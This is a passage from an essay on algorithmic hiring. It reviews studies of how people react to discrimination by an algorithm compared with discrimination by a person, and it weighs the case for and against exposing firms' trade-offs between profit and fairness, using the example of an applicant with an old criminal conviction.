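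Discrimination by the algorithm increased anger at the company less than discrimination by a person did, but participants had disliked automated screening from the start. By the end, they were at least as angry at the company that used the algorithm, though the difference could be due to chance. Asking about automation first may have drawn attention to it. In the study that compared two companies directly, participants judged the discriminating company a little less harshly when it used an algorithm (54 against 60). The evidence that people excuse an algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that automation protects a firm's reputation.

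### Whether a machine makes a disparity look deserved

Besides provoking less anger, discrimination by a machine may mislead people about the applicants. People may conclude that a manager who rejects nearly all the women who apply is sexist, but if a supposedly objective machine does the same, they may conclude that women are worse at the job. Publishing the disparity could then strengthen the stereotype behind it.

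Bonezzi and Ostinelli found evidence in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021) that people are less likely to see a disparity as biased when an algorithm produced it than when a human did, because they think algorithms are more likely to treat everyone equally. This was true of the general population and of members of stigmatised groups. Seeing less bias made people more inclined to endorse the stereotypes that lead to discrimination and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes.

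Other evidence that machines make disparities look deserved is weaker. An earlier draft of the paper by Bigman and colleagues includes a study in which either an algorithm or an employee gave immigrants from Central and South America lower credit limits. Participants agreed slightly more with stereotypes about immigrants and money when the algorithm had made the decision, but the difference of 0.18 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance. In the AeonTech study that measured outrage at the company, participants were no more likely to say that men were better at maths after reading about the algorithm than after reading about the specialist. A machine can probably make some disparities look deserved, but it doesn't always.

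### How the findings fit together

These studies compared machines with different people and asked different questions:

| Machine compared with | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | How much bias affected these ratings? | More in the machine's |
| Other participants | How much bias affected these ratings? | About the same |
| People in general | Does this disparity show bias? | Less often for the machine |
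| A human resources specialist | How outraged are you? | Less at the machine |

People can notice bias without blaming anyone for it. They may see, for example, that race affected a set of ratings and still think nobody meant any harm. People are also unusually bad at seeing their own bias, so a machine may show them more of it than introspection does and still seem fairer than a stranger.

Celiktutan and colleagues found that people saw as much bias in algorithms as in other people, but Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that they saw less in algorithms. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Celiktutan and colleagues showed participants actual ratings, named the feature that might have biased those ratings, and said that the algorithm had learned from human decisions. Participants may therefore have been less likely to assume that machines are neutral, but nobody has tested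 this explanation directly.

How people react to discrimination by a hiring system may depend on who is judging it. A warehouse manager may see his own habits more clearly in a system trained on his decisions, while a newspaper reader who compares that system with a manager she has never met may be more inclined to excuse the system.

### Reactions of the people affected

Most participants in the outrage studies were judging discrimination against somebody else. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Women showed a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

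In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied only members of the groups affected. In one experiment, 191 women read about a technology company whose recruiting algorithm had favoured either men or women. On a scale from 1 to 7, their opinion of the company averaged 2.5 when the algorithm had favoured men and 3.6 when it had favoured women. The women minded the discrimination, but the experiment included no human recruiter for comparison, so it cannot show whether they minded it less because a machine was responsible.

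The cause of the discrimination also mattered. In another experiment, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made errors when letting doctors in. When the errors disadvantaged Black doctors, participants were less willing to recommend the hospitals if the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.2 versus 4.0 out of 7). Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also report stronger reactions when an algorithm used proxies for race, but not when it used factual statistics about a group.

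One explanation is that people object most when an algorithm seems to sort people by social category as a prejudiced human would. Using accurate statistics looks more objective. But accurate statistics also make discrimination profitable, so people may object least when the firm's interest and society's actually conflict.

### Firms that openly choose accuracy or fairness

A neutral-looking system may not help a firm that has plainly chosen to accept a bias. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, tested this in three experiments with 484 people in Britain. Participants read that an invented company, FloCos, could set up its AI in two ways. One was very accurate at finding good CVs but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other gave both sexes equal chances but made more mistakes. Some participants read that FloCos had chosen the first,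 and the rest that it had chosen the second.

The researchers measured condemnation, such as anger and disgust, and praise, such as gratitude, on scales from 1 to 7. The second experiment was about dismissals instead of hiring. The third gave accuracy figures: 100% of the people hired by the biased system had the required skills, compared with either 90% or 60% of those hired by the fair one.

| Decision | Condemnation, biased system | Condemnation, fair system | Praise, biased system | Praise, fair system |
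|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2.58 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| Dismissal | 2.87 | 2.16 | 1.57 | 2.40 |
| Hiring, fair system 90% accurate | 2.27 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 2.73 |
| Hiring, fair system 60% accurate | 2.33 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

People condemned choosing the biased system more than choosing the fair one every time, even when the fair system would have filled four in ten jobs with people who lacked the skills. They also praised the fair choice more when that system was only slightly less accurate, but when its accuracy fell to 60%, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants who condemned the choice more also said they would speak worse of the company. Still, every average was below 3 out of 7, so few people can have felt strongly either way.

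The biased choice in the experiments was also unusually hard to defend, because the women it disadvantaged were as skilled as the men. But in the earlier example of six applicants, the firm rejected someone from the disadvantaged group because another applicant would produce more. People might condemn that rejection less, or not at all.

People may dislike the way a firm reached its decision. Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?* (2023) describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels on decisions that affect people's resources, freedoms or rights. In one experiment, 700 people imagined that their health insurer was planning to let an algorithm make certain choices. The more morally significant they thought the choices were, the more likely they were to say they would switch insurers.

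Dietvorst and Bartels concluded that people object to algorithmic decisions because they believe algorithms maximise one outcome and ignore competing values such as honesty and fairness. Participants also disliked people who tried to maximise one outcome when choosing which medicines to cover, but still trusted them more than algorithms. The objection is therefore partly to maximising itself, whether a person or an algorithm does it.

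People may respond differently to a hiring goal when it is written down. A manager who quietly hires whoever will sell the most may seem to be using his judgment, while a firm that states the same goal is openly maximising sales. Some of the anger that follows disclosure may be a reaction to the stated goal, even if the firm treats no group worse than the manager did.

### From scenarios to complaints, lawsuits and votes

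These experiments are a poor guide to the number of people who would take action. Participants learned within a minute or two that discrimination had happened and what had caused it, while a real applicant usually gets only a rejection letter. Participants also had nothing to lose by telling a researcher that they would criticise a company, whereas suing one can take years.

There is little evidence from real complaints. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti examined 621,219 written complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, from 2018 to 2021. About 4% contained words such as "algorithm", "software" or "computer". They narrowed these down to 2,244 complaints from older people, 264 of which also used words related to discrimination, such as "bias" or "fair". Those 264 were more negative in tone.

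This shows that some people complain about software, but it shows little about how much discrimination adds to the negativity of their complaints. A word such as "unfair" may count both as a sign of discrimination and as negative language, which would make complaints about discrimination look more negative partly because of how they were measured. The search for "fair" would also pick up any mention of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These people were complaining about financial companies, so they may have known more about what had happened to them than a rejected job applicant does.

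In hiring, knowing that software was involved may affect whether people act more than how angry they feel. Almost nobody complained under New York City's law, but thousands joined the Workday case after the court approved notices to them. The comparison is rough, since joining an existing case is easy and the Workday case covers far more people, but it suggests that even a somewhat less outraged public may respond once people are told they could be affected.

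Votes are even harder to predict, because people who agree that a system is unfair may want different remedies. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that favour marginalised groups as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The two sides disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised. A legislator who proposed a lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group could therefore expect strong opposition, even from people who dislike discrimination.

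The experiments described here concern sex, race, age and immigration, and none tests how people react when a machine rejects someone for an old conviction. Many people may think that the warehouse applicant brought the rejection on himself, or that counting his theft is just a precaution. Researchers could test this by rewriting the AeonTech story so that either a manager or an algorithm turns him away, and varying whether the theft happened one year ago or fifteen.

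## Whether bringing the conflict into the open does good

Exposing the firm's rule might not help the warehouse applicant. Voters might prefer a harsher rule. Even if the public took his side, the firm might scrap its system and go back to having managers decide.

### The case for exposure

The argument has four premises:

1. Employers already trade profit against fairness when they hire, whether or not anyone can see it.
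2. Automated hiring makes the trade-off visible and often measurable, provided that the firm keeps records and outsiders can examine them.
3. Once a trade-off is visible, people can argue about it and put a price on it, and somebody with authority, such as a legislature, can settle it.
4. Conflicts settled in this way usually turn out better than conflicts that managers settle privately.

If all four are true, bringing the conflict into the open does good.

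The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, defends this view in *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM. He compares an algorithm to a Geiger counter, which nobody blames for detecting radiation. Amazon built a hiring algorithm that turned out to discriminate against women. Mullainathan says this revealed bias among the staff whose decisions it had learned from, and that returning to purely human decisions would hide the bias again. He expects algorithms to force people to state their values and priorities, and thinks society will benefit from that conversation.

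The comparison to a Geiger counter is flawed because a hiring system that copies prejudice also adds to the harm by rejecting people. But a firm can learn from a system without using it to make decisions, for instance by running it only on past applications.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe what such a conversation might look like in court. In one example, a firm finds that security guards perform worse after more than three decades in the job, so its system favours people with less experience, which disadvantages older applicants. The system can produce many rankings, each with a different tolerance for the disparity, and estimate how each would affect performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that halving the disparity would lower performance by 0.2% and removing it would lower performance by 5%. The firm could hardly claim to need the whole disparity, but it might have a good argument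 for keeping half. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the algorithm cannot determine which trade-off is right.

Quantifying a trade-off can also change what people argue about. Research on bail in New York found that better predictions could in principle let courts jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, but it left open how much crime jailing someone must prevent to be justified. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes how Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed that question by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention, a far more radical criticism than saying the predictions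 are inaccurate.

### Whether the price is real

The philosopher Sina Fazelpour doubts that algorithms can precisely quantify trade-offs between social goals. A firm may report that a fairer system would be less accurate, but this may be true only of the software, not of the decisions people make with it. If a slightly less accurate system is easier to understand, recruiters may notice its mistakes more often and make better decisions overall.

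The price may also be wrong for the software itself. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that many different models can predict almost equally well. Let L(h) be the number of errors that model h makes, h* the most accurate model, and ε a number of extra errors too small to matter. The accurate models are all those for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

Making hiring fairer meaningfully reduces accuracy only if no model with nearly the best accuracy is fair enough. Suppose the most accurate model makes 200 errors per 1,000 applicants and has an impact ratio of 0.6. If another model makes 203 errors and has a ratio of 0.85, the firm could make its hiring much fairer with only three more errors per 1,000 applicants. A firm that trained only the first model would not know this, and might sincerely believe that it had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

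Kleinberg and colleagues have a partial answer, which is to let auditors retrain the system and check such claims. Auditors would then find the second model, but they would also need records of the final decisions to see how recruiters use the scores.

### Choices that people may prefer not to see

No society can both give every former offender a second chance and protect every employer and customer from risk. In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that when a society has to sacrifice something it regards as infinitely valuable, it often arranges the decision so that nobody has to admit the sacrifice. It may leave the decision to a body like a jury, which represents the community and gives no reasons. People can then keep affirming the value they sacrificed, and perhaps honour it better in other cases.

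When a warehouse manager hires some men with convictions and rejects others without explaining why, everyone can keep believing in both second chances and safety. If the firm instead published a rule that deducted 4 points for a six-year-old theft, it would be measuring forgiveness in points, and people might come to see a second chance as something an applicant earns with enough experience rather than something society owes him.

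Calabresi and Bobbitt thought concealment had drawbacks, because they also valued honesty and expected people to see through such arrangements eventually. The comparison with a jury gives another reason for exposure in hiring, since a jury hears both sides and has no stake in the result, while the manager works for one side and hears nothing from the other.

People sometimes discover that a sacrifice is avoidable only after they see it being made. In the early 1960s, a kidney centre in Seattle had too few dialysis machines, and a committee of local people chose which patients to treat. Press reports revealed that the members considered factors such as income and churchgoing, which appalled many readers. In 1972 Congress extended public health insurance to nearly everyone who needed dialysis. Publicity was only one reason, but a secret committee would have put no pressure on anyone to buy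 more machines. In hiring, cheap insurance against losses might similarly make some hard choices about applicants with old convictions unnecessary.

### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on the reason

Suppose three managers discuss the warehouse applicant. One believes punishment should end with the sentence, another thinks such an old theft no longer predicts anything, and the third needs somebody to start on Monday. They agree to hire him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Sunstein regards this as an important source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal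 Agreement* (1996), he suggests that such agreements matter in democratic discussion too.

Exposing the conflict could destroy such an agreement. If the firm asks the three managers how quickly its system should discount old convictions, the first may want it to ignore every completed sentence, the second will want to consult the research, and the third will care only when workers are scarce. Fazelpour makes a similar point about the phrase "good applicant". Leaving it vague lets people who understand it differently work together, because each has some discretion when choosing. He calls this constructive ambiguity and thinks it can support fair procedures and trust.

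Sunstein is also one of Kleinberg's co-authors, and his two positions are compatible. People can agree on a number for different reasons, just as they can agree on the outcome of a case. In the earlier example of six applicants, planners who gave the disadvantaged group between about 7% and 17% extra weight would all have hired the same three people, without needing to agree on a theory of equality.

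A hiring rule applies even to cases that nobody imagined when it was written. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, because they learn how much they care about one value compared with another only by choosing between specific policies. This is a good reason not to ask a company's board how much weight to give each value. The firm could instead run several rules on the same past applications and show its managers the applicants each rule would have selected. The managers could then choose between lists of people, which is much closer to the decisions they already know how to make.

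### One message for the public and another for officials

A legislature may want to deter theft and also to treat some thieves mercifully. The two aims conflict if potential thieves know about the mercy. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) imagines a world in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he calls acoustic separation. Lawmakers can then give the public strict rules about how to behave (conduct rules) and give judges more lenient rules about how to decide cases (decision rules).

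In practice, the public can find out what lawmakers tell judges, but technical language sometimes keeps people from understanding it. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of a court that says plainly that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuses an ignorant defendant in terms only lawyers understand.

Young people hear that a conviction will ruin their prospects, but managers quietly overlook old convictions. If firms had to publish how soon they forgive a theft, the warning might become less effective.

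This argument is weak for old convictions. A 20-year-old tempted to steal is unlikely to think about how a warehouse will treat him at 35. Hidden leniency also does not help people who believe the harsh message and so never apply.

Employers can also use separation against applicants. A firm might praise second chances on its careers page while telling its software vendor to reject anyone with a criminal record. The secrecy then protects the firm's reputation without making it more lenient toward applicants.

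Dan-Cohen limits his argument to criminal law and has doubts about the practice even there. He concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law but involves inescapable moral dilemmas. An employer has a weaker case for it than a legislature does, because nobody elected the employer to decide what the public should be allowed to know.

### Punishing firms for weighing costs

The economist Kip Viscusi has studied what happens when companies openly weigh safety against money. In 1994, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a latch change that would have cost $100,000 for new tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle. A jury ordered the company to pay $250 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. In 1999, another jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion over burns, partly because the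 company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Judges later overturned the award against Chrysler and cut the one against General Motors to about $1.1 billion.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested such reactions on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had analysed the risks and costs. If the company had placed a higher value on safety, they used that figure as a starting point and punished the company more heavily. Viscusi suggests that jurors compare a trivial sum, such as 50 cents, with an identifiable death, and ignore how unlikely the accident was. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi also found that the size of awards depended on how the economic analysis was presented at trial.

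Viscusi believes that companies have learned to avoid such analysis. In 2014, General Motors paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a defective ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, found no sign of a systematic safety study in the 315-page report that the company commissioned. Managers had told staff to avoid the word "defect". In meetings, people agreed that somebody should act while knowing that nobody would, a habit that became known as the "GM nod". Viscusi attributes this culture to the company's experience in court, which is plausible but hard to prove, since managers have other reasons to avoid bad news.

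Jurors may also be partly right. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the experimental results but suggests that jurors may be disagreeing with economists about blame rather than making a mental error. Many people think it is worse to foresee a death and decide that preventing it costs too much than never to consider the danger. The companies had also valued lives at roughly what courts award bereaved families, which Viscusi himself considers far too low. US transport regulators were using $9.1 million per life.

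A firm that writes "selecting more women would cost us $40,000 a year, so we decided against it" has given a plaintiff excellent evidence. In the FloCos experiments, people also condemned a company for knowingly choosing a biased system. A firm that never did the calculation may look more innocent, although it treats women no better.

An employer that uses a trained system has to record a target, but it doesn't have to record why it chose that target or what it would have given up by choosing another. It could also switch to a language model and ask it to "find the best candidate". Treating employers harshly for the trade-offs they write down might therefore push them towards the systems that reveal least about their aims.

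In US employment law, the danger is smaller in cases based purely on disparate impact, because judges decide those without a jury. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors did, although MacCoun doubts that judges are much less prone to hindsight bias. Viscusi proposes protecting honest analysis in court while making the penalties for unsafe products much larger. A similar law for hiring would not punish a firm for writing down a trade-off, but would still hold it liable for the choice it made.

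### Exposing the wrong thing

A screening system may be useless even if a newspaper correctly reports that it selects equal shares of every group. Narayanan, a computer scientist, describes how journalists tested Retorio, a product that assesses job applicants on video. When they added a bookshelf to the background of a recording, or glasses to the applicant's face, the same performance received a much higher score. An audit of group differences could miss this flaw.

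Narayanan argues that vendors gain publicity from passing bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether their products predict job performance. He also objects that these tools demean people by making them perform for a machine. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the harm falls mainly on people with lower incomes. Comparing groups within one system would not detect this disparity. He calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", because employers use the software to cover up a broken hiring process and then use fairness tests to cover up the software's faults.

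Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argue that we should ask whether an organisation should be making a decision this way at all before we debate fairness between groups, because that debate can make a fundamentally unjust institution look respectable. They say the owner of a consequential system should be able to justify it by explaining how its target relates to goals that everyone affected can accept, showing that its predictions are accurate, and giving people a way to challenge the result.

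Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare an arbitrary decision to a coach picking runners by the colour of their shoes. Even if the coach were consistent and treated every racial group alike, the rejected runners would still have a grievance. Private employers in the United States are often legally free to decide this arbitrarily, but the three argue that employers still owe applicants good reasons, out of respect for what is at stake.

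These are strong objections to publishing only impact ratios, but not to exposure in general. The journalists who added the bookshelf were running a counterfactual query, and they could not have discredited the product without testing it. Better measures can also cover more than the software. Jung and colleagues propose a way to detect unjustified disparities between similarly qualified people that works for both human and machine decisions. An auditor could apply it to a firm's final hiring decisions, so unfair treatment after a fair score could not stay hidden.

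The more serious problem is that public attention is limited. People who hear that a system has passed a bias audit may assume somebody has also checked whether it works.

Writing down a goal doesn't guarantee that anyone will discuss it, either. Narayanan cites algorithms that allocate organs for transplant. They have explicitly prioritised maximising benefits over considerations such as which patients are more deserving, and he says this large change in medical ethics seems to have happened with little public awareness or debate.

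### Losing the argument in public

People who see the conflict may decide that the firm is right. In 2016, journalists looked at the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that the service covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white ones. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but says that only democratic politics can settle how far a company should go to make up for centuries of injustice. He also notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States.

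Exposure can therefore threaten efforts to help disadvantaged groups as well as efforts to exclude them. Narayanan recalls that in 2017 Solon Barocas warned that many attempts to make algorithms fair might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people recognised them as such. A vendor that quietly adjusts its system to select more Black applicants could face this resistance if the adjustment became public. The federal government's recent retreat from disparate impact suggests that Barocas was right to expect resistance.

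The way people describe a trade-off can also favour one side. In the example of six applicants, somebody could report that fairness would reduce the firm's output by 2%, or that the firm turns away a disadvantaged applicant to gain 2%. Both describe the same facts, but the first takes the firm's profit as the natural starting point, and Kasy objects that most tests for bias do the same.

Anyone who defends exposure on democratic grounds has to accept that the public may choose badly. That is easier to accept if both sides get a fair hearing, and on this subject they may not. Employers have trade associations and lawyers, while people with convictions are often poor, and most states don't let people vote while they are in prison. But secrecy doesn't give people with convictions more power, because it leaves the decision with employers, who already have the advantage.

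### When every employer uses the same system

A bad decision by one manager matters less if the applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose that ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject her is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, its mistake about her is repeated ten times, and the chance is 30%. Three in ten suitable people are then shut out of all ten jobs.

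Each employer wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would give the same result. Somebody has to follow the same people across employers to see the difference.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that American law requires governments to have rational grounds for their decisions partly because people cannot take their case to another government. Private firms have more freedom, since a rejected applicant can usually apply to a competitor. That justification is much weaker if the competitor uses the same software. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one private firm is not usually morally wrong in itself, but becomes a serious concern when the same algorithm shuts a person out of much of the job market.

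Real hiring systems are less uniform than this example. Workday's customers choose which features to switch on, so Derek Mobley's rejections from more than 100 jobs do not prove that one program made the same mistake each time. Human managers who share a prejudice can also reject the same people everywhere, as happened to many Black applicants before 1964.

However, people with convictions have benefited from disagreement among managers. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, 39% of businesses were willing to accept workers with criminal records without any inducement. If ten businesses like these decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, but all ten would refuse if they shared a system that rejected everyone with a record.

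Exposure can also do the most good when employers share a system, because one test can reveal the rule and one correction can open all ten employers to the applicant. But if legislators or vendors settle on a harsh rule, applicants will no longer be able to find a more lenient manager elsewhere.

### Who gains when the conviction is old

An open debate would probably help the warehouse applicant, because the research on reoffending supports his case. Someone convicted last year might do worse, because the evidence that recently convicted people are a greater risk would be just as public.

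The debate would also have to address a moral question that the research cannot answer. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that many US states limit how far car insurers may hold events such as a death in the family against a customer, on the principle that people should not suffer for things beyond their control. The applicant chose to steal, so on this principle the employer may count the theft. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also object to decisions based on things people cannot change, because such decisions leave them no way to improve their prospects. Nothing the applicant does at 35 can undo a conviction from when he was 20. Giving less weight to old convictions respects both ideas, because it holds him responsible for the theft but also takes his later conduct into account.

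The people who could lose are those whom managers already forgive, and nobody seems to know how many there are. The closest evidence comes from government. According to Narayanan, officials sometimes alter the information they enter into a system because they think its decision would be unjust. Judges also override risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. A hiring manager might likewise override a system's rejection of an applicant who seems honest and remorseful.

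This kind of mercy depends on whom the manager meets and likes. A man whose cousin already works at the warehouse may get a chance to explain himself, while a stranger with the same record gets a rejection letter. Evidence from the first stage of hiring doesn't show that white men benefit most. In Agan and Starr's experiment, before employers had to remove the question about criminal records, a conviction cut callbacks by about 40% for Black applicants and 38% for white ones. But the applicants were fictitious, so no manager met them, and leniency may matter more in person.

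Lawmakers could try to keep some of this leniency by having the written rule limit how much a conviction may count against an applicant. Managers could then be more lenient than the rule required, but not less. If the firm recorded each exception, an auditor could check whether managers were making them more often for white applicants than for Black ones. But managers who have to record every exception, and may have to defend it if the person they hired reoffends, will probably make fewer of them.
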